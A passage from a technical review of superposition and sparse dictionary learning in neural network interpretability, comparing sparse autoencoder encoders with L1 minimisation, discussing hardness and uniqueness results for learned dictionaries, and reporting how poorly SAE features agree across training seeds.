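For k = 50, m = 65,536, ε = 0.5 and η = 0.01, the first factor is 400 and the logarithm is 16.39, so about 6,560 dimensions are enough. If every active strength is 1, treating the interference as exactly Gaussian reduces this to about 5,500. Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features in up to 512 dimensions, closely match the Gaussian estimate when failures are rare.

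The table compares the laws for the same k and m, with random dictionaries and no noise. For L1 minimisation, it uses the constants from Cai and Zhang's theorem and the weak threshold.

| Decoder | Codes | Dimensions grow like | For k = 50, m = 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 minimisation | Every | k log(m/k) | About 30,000 are enough |
| L1 minimisation | Typical | k log(m/k) | About 500 |
| Linear, error below 0.5 | Every | k², up to logarithms | About 536,000 are enough |
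| Linear, error below 0.5 | Typical | k log m | About 6,560 are enough |

The figure of 536,000 comes from the argument with overlaps of at most ε/k, again with a failure probability of 0.01. It isn't useful at this size, because 65,536 dimensions would be enough to give every feature an orthogonal direction. The matching lower bound doesn't apply either, because its stated condition requires m to exceed 2.5 million for these values of k and ε. So k² describes how the required width grows, but it doesn't determine how wide a particular layer has to be.

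The large gap between typical and worst-case linear decoding comes from the signs of the overlaps. In 6,560 dimensions, a typical overlap is about 0.012. Fifty such overlaps with random signs add up to about 0.09, well within the tolerance of 0.5. If they all have the same sign, they add up to 0.62 and the decoder fails, even though none of the overlaps is unusually large.

A tolerance of 0.5 is also loose. It is small enough to distinguish a feature of strength 1 from an absent one, but not a feature of strength 0.2. To detect the weaker feature reliably, the error must stay below 0.1, which raises the requirement to about 164,000 dimensions. The requirement may be much lower if most strengths are small, because the derivation still works with k replaced by the sum of the squared strengths. If that sum is 5 instead of 50, about 16,400 dimensions are enough.

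### Capacity and recovery

These results all concern capacity, the number of features a layer could hold in a form that some decoder can read. Vompa's bound implies that a layer with 4,096 dimensions could hold 65,536 features, with up to 31 active at a time, and still allow linear decoding to within 0.5 on a typical input. That is good evidence that superposition is compatible with simple readouts, but it doesn't show that any trained model arranges its features this way.

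The weakest assumption is that directions are random and independent of the strengths. Training sets the directions in response to which features occur together and how strongly. Recovery could therefore be harder than the bound suggests if features that occur together have similar directions, or easier if training assigns interfering directions to features that never occur in the same input. Vompa describes the connection between linear accessibility and the workings of language models as speculative.

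The failure probability is over the random choice of dictionary for a fixed support, but a trained model has one dictionary and many inputs. Averaged over random dictionaries, recovery fails on 1% of inputs, so at least 90% of dictionaries fail on no more than 10% of inputs. Even this weaker guarantee doesn't carry over to a trained dictionary, because it isn't a random draw.

Recovering the features of a trained model is harder still, because the L1 guarantees and Vompa's bound assume a known dictionary D, which a researcher doesn't have. The network can use features without an explicit list of them, because training can adjust the next layer's weights to extract whichever ones are useful.

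Later layers may also do more than linear decoding. Vompa cites a proof by Liu and colleagues that transformers can carry out iterative sparse decoding across their layers. If language models do this, they could pack features more densely than one round of inner products can separate, and linear probes could miss features that the model uses.

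## Does a sparse autoencoder find the sparse code?

The guarantees for L1 minimisation don't automatically cover sparse autoencoders (SAEs), even though an SAE's training loss is almost the same as the lasso's objective. A trained SAE predicts the code for a new activation in one step, using fixed weights, instead of minimising that objective. The lasso might therefore find a better code with the same dictionary.

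### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder of a standard SAE turns an activation y into a code

x̂ = ReLU(Wy + b),

where W is a matrix with m rows and d columns, b is a vector of m constants, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. The entries of Wy + b are called pre-activations. The decoder rebuilds the activation as ŷ = Dx̂ + c, where c is a constant vector. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise the average, over many activations, of

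½‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖x̂‖₁,

with the columns of D held at unit length. For a layer with 768 dimensions and a dictionary of 16,896 columns, W and D have about 13 million entries each.

If c is zero, this is the lasso objective. The lasso allows any m strengths for each activation, whereas the SAE computes them using the same W and b for every activation. With D fixed, any code the encoder can output is also available to the lasso, so the encoder's loss can equal the lasso's but can't be lower. The difference in loss is the amortisation gap. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) notes that the gap is zero only if the encoder is expressive enough, and trained well enough, to return an optimal code for every activation. Most experiments instead measure the gap by how far each method's codes are from the true ones.

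A simple way to solve the lasso is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA). It starts with x = 0 and repeats the update

x ← S(x + ηDᵀ(y − Dx)),

where η is a small step size and S moves each entry towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. The first update gives S(ηDᵀy). If strengths can't be negative, this is an SAE encoder with W = ηDᵀ and every entry of b equal to −ηλ. The second update is where they part. It works from the residual y − Dx, so it can lower a strength that came only from overlap with another column. A faster version, FISTA, adds momentum. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put its usual cost at 100 to 300 steps per activation.

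With the three primary colours from earlier, placed 120 degrees apart in a plane, a single encoder step can miss a colour that L1 minimisation recovers. Any two codes for the same point differ by a multiple of (1,1,1), so the nonnegative code with the lowest L1 norm has at least one zero. L1 minimisation with nonnegative strengths therefore recovers every mixture of at most two primaries. If the true code is (1, 0.2, 0), the inner products of the three columns with y are 0.9, −0.3 and −0.6, because each pair of columns has an inner product of −0.5. An encoder with W = Dᵀ and b = 0 then returns (0.9, 0, 0), which leaves out the second colour.

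### Why no choice of weights is enough

Other weights would handle this mixture correctly but fail on another. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that if a dictionary has more columns than rows and any two features can be active together, no linear encoder followed by a ReLU returns every sparse code exactly, even where another algorithm could.

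The proof for nonnegative strengths starts with the case b = 0. Since y = Dx, the pre-activations are Px, where P = WD. P is an m × m matrix, but its rank is at most d because everything passes through the d-dimensional activation. If only feature i is active, with strength 1, the encoder has to return 1 in position i, so Pᵢᵢ = 1. If features i and j are both active with strength 1, position i must still be 1, so Pᵢᵢ + Pᵢⱼ = 1 and therefore Pᵢⱼ = 0. This holds for every pair, so P is the identity matrix and has rank m, which is a contradiction because m is larger than d. Including b doesn't help if strengths can vary, because the encoder would have to return t for every strength t, which forces bᵢ = 0.

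The geometric reason is that the pre-activations lie in a flat set with at most d dimensions inside the m-dimensional space of codes. A ReLU sets negative entries to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so every active strength has to be right before the ReLU. In the colour example, the codes for mixtures of two primaries form three quarter-planes that meet like the floor and two walls in the corner of a room. The pre-activations all lie in one plane, and setting their negative entries to zero can't move every point to its correct place on the three quarter-planes.

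Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019) gave conditions under which shallow ReLU autoencoders recover sparse codes. O'Neill and colleagues argue that these results don't contradict the new theorem because they are local or probabilistic. They assume that the weights start close to the true dictionary, or that the codes come from a suitable random distribution, and they guarantee only approximate or highly probable recovery. The new theorem concerns whether one encoder can recover every code exactly. It also covers only encoders that make a single pass, so it doesn't apply to algorithms that refine their answer.

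This reply removes the contradiction, but it also shows that the theorem establishes little about typical inputs. An encoder whose strengths were all off by 0.01 would have a nonzero gap and still be useful. Vompa's bound showed that even linear decoding can be accurate enough on typical inputs if the layer is wide enough. We can only find the size of the gap by experiment.

### Measuring the gap

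O'Neill and colleagues generated artificial activations from 16 features in 8 dimensions, with 3 features active at a time. They scored each method by pairing learned features with true ones and averaging the absolute correlation between their strengths. This mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is 1 for perfect recovery and ignores the scale of the strengths. They compared four methods:

- a standard SAE
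- an SAE whose encoder is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network with at least one extra hidden layer
- sparse coding, which optimises each code separately and learns its own dictionary
- an SAE with inference-time optimisation, which keeps the SAE's dictionary but optimises each code separately.

In the cleanest comparison, all the methods used the true dictionary. Inference-time optimisation scored highest, with a best MCC of about 0.75, and the MLP encoders scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE encoder. When the encoders trained directly on the true codes, an MLP with 1,024 hidden units finished about 0.1 above the SAE. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than the other three. Inference-time optimisation did only about as well as the plain SAE in that test, which suggests that the SAE's dictionary limited its score.

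These sizes are hard even for L1 minimisation. By the weak-threshold formula given earlier, recovering typical codes with 3 of 16 features active takes about 7.9 dimensions, and the test had 8. Basis pursuit with the true dictionary would probably fail on many of these codes. O'Neill and colleagues also drew the strengths from a normal distribution centred on zero, so about half were negative, and an encoder that ends in a ReLU can't return negative values. A larger test had 1,000 features, 200 dimensions and 20 active features, well below the limit of about 48 active features that the same formula gives. The MLP's lead over the SAE was slightly larger there, so the encoder also loses accuracy on codes far from the limit of recovery.

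Features in these tests were equally common. When O'Neill and colleagues made some features much more frequent and stronger than others, the best MCC with a known dictionary rose to about 0.85. With the dictionary unknown, scores fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6. The methods ranked in roughly the same order, though sparse coding's lead narrowed.

They also trained three encoders on activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, using 406 million tokens of text. GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each of 500 randomly chosen features per method. A second instance used each explanation to predict which new examples would activate the feature. Both missed activations and false alarms lower the F1 score of these predictions.

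| Encoder | Normalised squared error | Active features | Features never active | Median F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | About 0.6 |
| MLP, 8,448 hidden units | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Sparse coding, 100 steps | 0.070 | 18.6 | 0% | About 0.6 |

The MLP had a lower error than the SAE with fewer active features, so the standard encoder could be improved on. Sparse coding is harder to judge. It used about half as many features, but only after O'Neill and colleagues discarded feature strengths below 0.00001, and they suspect that its training was far from optimal. They have no firm explanation for the MLP's much higher F1 score.

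The F1 result answers the worry that a more powerful encoder's features would be harder to interpret. Another worry, which O'Neill and colleagues attribute to Bricken and colleagues (2023), is that a powerful encoder might find features that the network doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider a linear encoder too restrictive, because many rounds of nonlinear computation produce the activations and a linear encoder may miss some of what they contain. But the next layer's neurons also start by applying a linear map to the activations, and a high F1 score doesn't show that the network uses a feature.

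### Shrinkage, and the move away from L1

Even a perfect encoder would inherit the shrinkage that the L1 penalty causes in the lasso. Suppose that a column is orthogonal to the other active columns and has an inner product of a with the activation. Its strength x then minimises

(x − a)²/2 + λ|x|.

For positive x, the slope of the loss is x − a + λ, so the minimum is at x = a − λ whenever a is above λ. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1.0 becomes 0.8, where the loss is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, compared with 0.20 at the correct strength. A true strength of 0.3 becomes 0.1, so shrinkage reduces the strong feature by a fifth and the weak one by two thirds.

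Statisticians have known about this effect since early work on the lasso. O'Neill and colleagues credit Wright and Sharkey (2024) with identifying it in SAEs, where it is also called feature suppression. Several new designs followed, each changing how the SAE enforces sparsity.

Gated SAEs, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, use one set of pre-activations to determine which features are active and another to determine their strengths. The L1 penalty acts only on the first set, so it no longer pulls the strengths down directly.

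JumpReLU SAEs, from the same group later that year, set every pre-activation below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged. With a threshold of 0.2, a pre-activation of 1.0 stays at 1.0, whereas subtracting 0.2 before a ReLU would give 0.8. The training loss penalises the L0 count instead of the L1 norm. The count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one.

TopK SAEs need no sparsity penalty because they keep only the k largest pre-activations and set the others to zero. Makhzani and Frey proposed the idea in 2013, and Gao and colleagues (2024) scaled it to a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. A variant called BatchTopK fixes the average number of active features across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more features than others.

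No single SAE design seems to be standard now, but the L1 penalty is no longer central. Costa and colleagues treated the ReLU version as one of four one-pass baselines, alongside JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK, and Vompa used only TopK. Many current SAEs therefore don't include the L1 relaxation in their training objective.

These SAEs bring back the L0 count but are not guaranteed to solve the NP-hard problem. TopK selects the largest pre-activations, which may not belong to the best support. In the colour example with W = Dᵀ and k = 2, a TopK encoder that excludes negative strengths still misses the second colour, because that colour's pre-activation is −0.3. The rank argument also applies to all three designs, since each strength they keep is still a linear function of the activation plus a constant.

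### Encoders that take several steps

An encoder can avoid the rank argument by using the residual, the part of the input that its first guess left unexplained. At each step, MP-SAE, the matching-pursuit SAE described earlier, chooses the column whose inner product with the residual is largest and adds that inner product to the column's strength. It needs no separate encoder weights. In the colour example, its first four steps give (0.9, 0, 0), (0.9, 0.15, 0), (0.975, 0.15, 0) and (0.975, 0.1875, 0), which approach the true code (1, 0.2, 0).

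It does less well when columns overlap positively. Take two columns with an overlap of 0.5 and true strengths of 1 and 0.5:

| Method | First strength | Second strength |
|---|---|---|
| True code | 1 | 0.5 |
| One pass with W = Dᵀ | 1.25 | 1 |
| Matching pursuit, two steps | 1.25 | 0.375 |
| Lasso, λ = 0.1 | 0.93 | 0.43 |

Barin-Pacela and colleagues criticise matching pursuit because the first column absorbs part of the second one's contribution, and because the method never revises a strength once it has set it. The second criticism is slightly too strong, as the colour example shows, because MP-SAE can choose the same column again and increase its strength, but can't reduce it. Here the first strength needs a negative correction, but MP-SAE always picks the largest inner product, not the largest absolute value. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also say that FISTA converges to the correct strengths,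 which overlooks shrinkage. The lasso also has errors in this example, though they are smaller than MP-SAE's.

Subtracting the chosen column's contribution can never lengthen the residual, so extra steps never make MP-SAE's reconstruction worse. *From Flat to Hierarchical* tests this on activations from the vision model DINOv2 by changing the number of active features after training. MP-SAE's reconstruction improved steadily as the number rose, whereas TopK SAEs could get worse, apparently because their dictionaries had specialised in combinations of exactly k columns. MP-SAE's steady improvement is useful when the true number of active features is unknown.

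The encoder also affects which features an SAE learns. On CLIP, which represents images and captions in a shared space, *From Flat to Hierarchical* found that standard SAEs mostly learned features that responded either to images or to text. MP-SAE learned many that responded to both. A researcher using only the standard SAE might conclude that CLIP represents images and text separately.

Vompa's IHT-SAE, named after iterative hard thresholding, starts with the code from a learned single pass. Each later step adjusts all the strengths using their columns' inner products with the residual, then keeps at most the k largest. Unlike MP-SAE, it can reduce a strength or drop a column that it chose too early, and its number of steps doesn't depend on the number of active features.

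More refinement steps helped on CLIP but not on the language model Qwen3-4B. Replacing CLIP's activations with the SAE's reconstructions increased the model's loss by 0.056 with a single pass, 0.029 with four steps and 0.026 with 16. On Qwen3-4B, where 16 steps did worse than a single pass in the earlier table, four steps made almost no difference and eight made the result worse. MP-SAE did best on both models. Vompa attributes MP-SAE's advantage on Qwen3-4B to a few extremely large strengths, which a greedy method can subtract first, before they distort the weaker ones. Each encoder trained its own dictionary, so these results compare encoders and dictionaries together and don't isolate the amortisation gap.

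### New combinations of familiar features

An encoder learns from the combinations of features in its training data, whereas the lasso solves a separate problem for each activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested whether this difference matters when familiar features appear in new combinations. They generated artificial activations from a random dictionary, with feature strengths between 0 and 1. The first feature appeared only with features from the first half of the list during training, and only with features from the second half in the test. A simple classifier then predicted from each method's codes whether the first feature's strength was above 0.5. A classifier that relied on the features that appeared with the first one during training would do well in training but fail in the test.

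FISTA with the true dictionary reached an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every dictionary size from 50 to 10,000 features, so the activations contained the information and L1 minimisation could extract it. When FISTA learned its own dictionary, by alternately updating the codes and the dictionary's columns, it reached 0.92 with up to 500 features, compared with 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. With larger dictionaries it recovered the true codes less well, and its MCC fell to about 0.3 at 10,000 features. The SAEs' codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

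The SAEs performed poorly even with much more training data. With 100 features, 10 of them active, and 47 dimensions, increasing the training set from 100 to 1,000 samples raised the MCC of FISTA with a learned dictionary from about 0.5 to 0.98. The ReLU and TopK SAEs levelled off between 0.35 and 0.45, even with 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1. L1 minimisation needs only about 33 dimensions here according to the weak-threshold formula, well below the 47 available, so the SAEs failed on a problem that L1 minimisation can solve.

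These failures could come from the encoder or the dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this by freezing each trained SAE's dictionary and replacing its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs this barely changed the MCC, which stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95. Starting FISTA from the SAE's code made no difference after 100 steps, as expected for a convex problem. They conclude that the dictionary is the main bottleneck, since no solver can find the right code when the dictionary's columns point in the wrong directions.

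The TopK results complicate this conclusion. With 100 features, the TopK dictionary's columns had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA using that dictionary reached an MCC of about 0.87 on new combinations. But only about half of the features that the TopK encoder activated were correct, and its codes scored no higher than 0.45 in the data-scaling test, which used the same numbers of features and dimensions. The amortisation gap therefore seems to be large in the one case where the dictionary is good enough to reveal it. With a poor dictionary, even a better solver can't find the correct codes, so the gap is hidden.

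With 5,000 features, all the dictionaries were poor, including the one FISTA learned. When 10 features were truly active, the ReLU SAE activated about 120, of which roughly one was correct. JumpReLU activated about 300 and did no better. TopK activated the right number, but only 3% of its choices were correct, so an SAE can produce a code with the right L0 and almost entirely the wrong support.

For real language models there is no true code to compare with, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues measured how accurately classifiers could label texts using each method's codes. The table gives average accuracy over eight datasets.

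| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| FISTA codes with a learned dictionary | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA did better than the SAE, a TopK model with 16,384 features, on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points. This shows that solving for each code separately is practical at that size. It is weak evidence that the codes are correct, because raw activations, which aren't sparse codes, did almost as well. Also, no combinations of concepts were deliberately withheld from the texts, and Barin-Pacela and colleagues know of no public natural-language benchmark that withholds them.

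## What changes when the dictionary must be learned too?

A researcher who opens a trained network finds activations but no dictionary, so D has to come from the data too. Put N activations side by side as the columns of a matrix Y, and their codes as the columns of X. With an L1 penalty, dictionary learning minimises

½‖Y − DX‖² + λ‖X‖₁

over both D and X, where ‖X‖₁ is the total L1 norm of all the codes and no column of D may be longer than 1. If we fix D, this is a separate lasso problem for each activation. If we fix X, it is a least-squares problem for D. Each of these is convex, but the joint problem is not.

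### Why the L1 norm no longer makes the problem convex

When the dictionary D must be learned along with the codes X, the L1 penalty is still convex, but the full loss isn't, because the reconstruction DX multiplies one unknown by the other. Suppose the activations are (1,0) and (0,1), and the columns of D are these same two vectors. Each code then has a single 1, and the total L1 norm is 2. Swapping the two columns, and the two entries of each code, gives an equally good solution. Halfway between these solutions, every entry of D and X is ½. The total L1 norm is still 2, but DX reconstructs both activations as (½,½), with a total squared error of 1. The loss is therefore higher at the midpoint than at either solution, which can't happen with a convex function.

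A dictionary with ten columns has 3.6 million equally good orderings, which is harmless because any of them would do. But a non-convex loss can also have spurious minima, where no small change helps although a much better solution exists elsewhere. For example, suppose four activations of length 1 lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 10°, 70° and 110°, and the dictionary has three columns, with one nonzero entry allowed per code. Columns at 5°, 70° and 110° give the minimum total squared error, 0.015. If the search starts with columns at 0°, 10° and 90° instead, the first two columns fit their activations perfectly, and the last two activations share the column at 90°, which is the best single column for that pair. Alternately updating the codes and the columns therefore changes nothing, and the error stays at 0.234, about 15 times the minimum.

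### Hardness results

Tillmann (2014), in *On the Computational Intractability of Exact and Approximate Dictionary Learning*, proves that it is NP-hard to find D and X with DX = Y and as few nonzero entries in X as possible, even when D is square. With a known invertible D, each activation y has only one code, D⁻¹y, so the hardness in the square case comes from choosing the dictionary.

The activations (1,1), (2,2), (1,−1) and (3,−3) have codes with eight nonzero entries in total if the dictionary's columns lie along the axes, but only four if the columns lie along (1,1) and (1,−1). Tillmann's proof starts from an NP-hard problem called matrix sparsification: given a matrix M, find the invertible matrix B for which BM has the fewest nonzero entries. Setting Y = M turns this into dictionary learning, because X = D⁻¹M, so the inverse of the dictionary that gives the sparsest X is the best B.

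Allowing more nonzero entries than the minimum doesn't make the problem much easier. For any ε > 0, no polynomial-time algorithm gets within a factor of 2^((log d)^(1−ε)) of the minimum. This assumes that deterministic algorithms can't solve all of NP in quasi-polynomial time, as does Amaldi and Kann's result for a known dictionary.

*Computational Intractability of Dictionary Learning for Sparse Representation* (Razaviyayn, Tseng and Luo, 2015) gives a second proof that dictionary learning is NP-hard, by reduction from a graph-cutting problem. It also gives an algorithm that provably converges to stationary points, where the loss is flat to first order. A stationary point can be a spurious minimum, so this guarantee is much weaker than a guarantee of finding the best dictionary.

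Both hardness results are about the worst case. Tillmann's hard instances are matrices of zeros and ones that need not have come from a sparse dictionary, whereas interpretability researchers hope that their activations did.

### When the data determine the dictionary

Suppose Y = DX, where D is the true dictionary and each column of X is a code with at most k nonzero entries. Reordering the columns of D and the rows of X to match gives another exact solution, as does doubling a column of D and halving the corresponding row of X. The data can therefore determine D only up to the order and scale of its columns.

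Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006), in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*, proved that under certain conditions the activations determine the dictionary, up to the order and scaling of its columns. Hillar and Sommer (2011) set out these conditions in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* Different codes with at most k nonzero entries must give different activations, which means the spark of D is above 2k. Every set of k columns must be the support of at least k + 1 codes, and those codes must have no accidental linear dependencies. Aharon and colleagues also imposed similar conditions on any alternative dictionary and its codes. Hillar and Sommer removed these additional conditions, so an alternative dictionary only has to fit every activation with k-sparse codes.

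The proof is easiest to picture with three columns that point along the edges meeting in the corner of a room. If two features are active at a time, each activation lies in the plane of the floor or of one of two walls. With enough activations in each plane, any other three-column dictionary with two-entry codes must produce the same three planes. Each of its columns then lies along the line where two of those planes meet.

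Covering every support takes (k + 1) · C(m,k) activations, where C(m,k) is the number of ways to choose k columns from m. For 16,384 columns, this is about 400 million activations when k = 2, three trillion when k = 3 and 10¹⁸² when k = 64. Hillar and Sommer say experiments suggest much less data is enough. Still, real text doesn't contain every combination of 64 features, so SAE training never covers every support.

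Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, show that fewer supports suffice if every column belongs to the same number r of supports and is the only column those r supports share. If 1,024 dictionary columns are arranged in a 32 × 32 grid, the grid's rows and columns give 64 supports of size 32, with r = 2. Each support still needs on the order of k · C(m,k) codes, so the total remains impractically large. If noise is small enough, their theorem also guarantees that the error in the recovered columns is at most proportional to it.

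They also cover the case where the researcher overestimates m, which matters because nobody knows how many features a network has. If the learned dictionary has m′ columns, it contains at least m − (r − 1)(m′ − m) of the true ones, provided that m′(r − 1) < mr. In the grid example, a dictionary with 1,100 columns must contain at least 948 of the 1,024 true ones, and one with 1,500 columns at least 548. The guarantee disappears at 2,048 columns, and it would already be gone at 1,100 if each column belonged to 32 supports.

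The theorems guarantee that a dictionary is the right one if it fits every activation closely with k-sparse codes, but they don't provide an algorithm for finding it, and the search is still hard. An algorithm stuck at a spurious minimum doesn't contradict uniqueness, because its fit is worse. Garfinkle and Hillar point out that a researcher can confirm a proposed solution by checking that it meets their assumptions, though they know of no efficient way to do so in general. Deciding whether a dictionary satisfies the spark condition alone is NP-hard, even though almost every dictionary with d ≥ 2k does.

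### A setting with an efficient method

Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, avoid the non-convex search when D is square and invertible, there is no noise, and each feature is active independently at random. They look for one row of X at a time, that is, the strengths of one feature across all activations. Since X = D⁻¹Y, each row of X is a weighted sum of the rows of Y. Combining two rows of X usually produces more nonzero entries than either has alone, so the rows of X are the sparsest vectors of this form. Spielman and colleagues therefore choose weights w by solving

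minimise ‖wᵀY‖₁ subject to rᵀw = 1.

This is a linear program. The constraint excludes w = 0, and r is one of the activations or the sum of two.

To see why this works, let b be the code of r and let z = Dᵀw. Then wᵀY = zᵀX, and the constraint becomes bᵀz = 1. With enough random codes, ‖zᵀX‖₁ is roughly proportional to ‖z‖₁, so the program puts all of z on the largest entry of b, which satisfies the constraint with the smallest L1 norm. If b = (3,1,0), for example, z = (⅓,0,0) has a norm of ⅓, while z = (0,1,0) has a norm of 1. The output is a multiple of the row of X for the strongest feature in r. If the two largest entries of b are equal, as in (1,1,0), adding a second activation that shares one feature can make one entry the largest. For example, (1,1,0) + (1,0,1) = (2,1,1). Solving the program for many choices of r yields every row, and a greedy step keeps the d sparsest independent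 ones.

The method provably recovers D and X with high probability if each code has at most about √d nonzero entries on average and N is of order d² log² d. For d = 768, ignoring constants, that is 28 active features and 26 million activations. Far fewer activations are enough to determine the dictionary, about d log d, or 5,100 ignoring constants. Random codes therefore require far fewer activations than the enormous counts in the earlier theorems.

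The method's first step fails under superposition, where D has more columns than rows. The m rows of X then can't all be weighted sums of the d rows of Y unless the rows of X are linearly dependent. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover superposition, which is the reason interpretability researchers need dictionary learning.

### What theory predicts for SAEs

Klindt and colleagues argue that networks trained as classifiers represent the variables behind their inputs linearly, and that sparse coding can then recover these variables up to order. As evidence of linearity, they show that adding a vision model's activations for an elephant to those for a pink ball gives roughly its activations for an image of both. This supports y = Dx, but recovery also requires the data to determine D and the training method to find it.

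Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when an SAE recovers the true features. They study a simplified SAE that encodes y as ReLU(Dᵀy), has no bias terms and trains on reconstruction error without an L1 penalty. They assume that features activate independently. If features that share a dimension form opposite pairs, the true dictionary minimises the loss, but the codes can still be wrong. For example, suppose the second and third features point in opposite directions and the three strengths are (0.5, 1.0, 0.8). The activation is then (0.5, 0.2), and the SAE returns (0.5, 0.2, 0), which makes the strongest feature look weaker than the first and omits the third.

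The activation contains only the difference 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2, so no decoder could recover both strengths from it. L1 minimisation would return the same code as the SAE.

Cui and colleagues also have a positive result. If no two feature directions overlap positively, and the probability that any given feature is active approaches zero, the true dictionary minimises the loss and the codes are correct. Nearly every nonzero input then contains a single feature, and the ReLU removes the negative readings of the others. The overlap condition is very restrictive because at most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet it, so a layer with 768 dimensions could hold at most 1,536 such features.

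They add that the minimiser is unique when the SAE has exactly as many columns as there are features, but this seems to need a further condition. For example, if four features in a plane form two opposite pairs at right angles, an SAE with the true dictionary rotated by 45° still reconstructs every activation perfectly. It represents a single feature of strength 1 using two columns at strength 0.71 each, so its L1 norm is 1.41 instead of 1. An L1 penalty would therefore favour the true dictionary here, but the reconstruction error is zero for both.

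*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) reports a related ambiguity in artificial data whose true features lie in a low-dimensional region of the activation space. The SAEs reliably recovered the region, but different training runs divided it into different dictionary columns.

### How far trained dictionaries agree

For real networks, researchers can't compare a learned dictionary with the true one, but they can compare two SAEs trained from different random starting weights. Early results were encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run.

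Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two SAEs from different seeds on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same data in the same order. They paired the columns one to one to maximise the average cosine similarity, and did the same for the encoder weights. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% were shared. When they trained nine SAEs from different seeds, about 35% of the features in one SAE appeared in none of the other eight.

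Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and counted how often each column had a close match in another run. The average was about 75%, but few columns were near it. Many had a match in nearly every run, and a smaller group had one in almost none. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) applies a stricter threshold and finds that the match rate rises with more training.

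| Source | Dictionary columns | Similarity required | Share matched between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose, Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 0.7, encoder and decoder | 42% |
| Paulo and Belrose, Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 0.7, encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues, GPT-2 | 16,384 | 0.7, decoder | About 75% |
| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, 200 million activations | 16,384 | 0.9, decoder | 20% |
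| *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, 101 million activations | 2,048 | 0.9, decoder | 31% |

The rows differ in model, threshold and training, so they don't give one rate of agreement for SAEs. When Paulo and Belrose varied one setting at a time on Pythia, agreement fell with more columns or more active features and rose with longer training.

Learned features also change with the size of the dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Leask and colleagues (2025) for this finding and for the conclusion that the features are not canonical units of analysis. Paulo and Belrose describe a common pattern in which a larger SAE has several more specific features in place of a single feature in a smaller one.

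A clear label doesn't show that a feature is reproducible. One Pythia feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 when used to predict where the feature was active. Its counterpart in the other SAE had a similarity to it of only 0.10 and responded to characters inside longer words.

### Why the runs disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the non-convex loss and its many local minima. Reordered copies of the same dictionary can't be the cause, because the matching already corrects for order. Local minima could produce disagreement either because training gets stuck at dictionaries that are worse than the best one, or because several different dictionaries are about equally good.

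On artificial data, SAE training can miss a dictionary that another method finds. In the data-scaling test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, SAEs failed even with far more data than FISTA with a learned dictionary needed to succeed, so the SAEs or their training caused the failure.

For language models, there is better evidence that several dictionaries fit about equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the columns from many runs, built new SAEs from the most reproducible ones and trained them briefly. If the unstable columns arose only because training got stuck in a poor solution, removing them should have improved the fit noticeably, but the new SAEs explained about as much variance as ordinary ones. The unstable columns also mattered less to begin with, since removing them did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones.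 Gerasimov and colleagues chose that ratio to account for how rarely the unstable columns are active.

Unstable columns from different runs also lie in much the same region of the activation space, as they did in the artificial data. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that the runs learn different axes for the same region. This is plausible, but the region's effective dimension is 59% to 65% of that of the full space (about 80% for the stable columns), and any two regions this large would overlap somewhat.

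A wrong data model could create this ambiguity. Suppose a feature is a point on a circle, like the days of the week, and an SAE has three evenly spaced columns for it. If the data are spread evenly around the circle, turning all three columns by 60° gives an equally good dictionary, but each new column has a similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest old one. The uniqueness theorems don't apply to such data, because no particular set of directions produced them.

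The effect of dictionary size fits this account. If a fixed list of directions had produced the activations, we might expect larger SAEs to agree on that list and differ only in their surplus columns. This evidence is weak because a larger dictionary also needs more training, and Garfinkle and Hillar's guarantee covers less with each surplus column, even when the data model is right.

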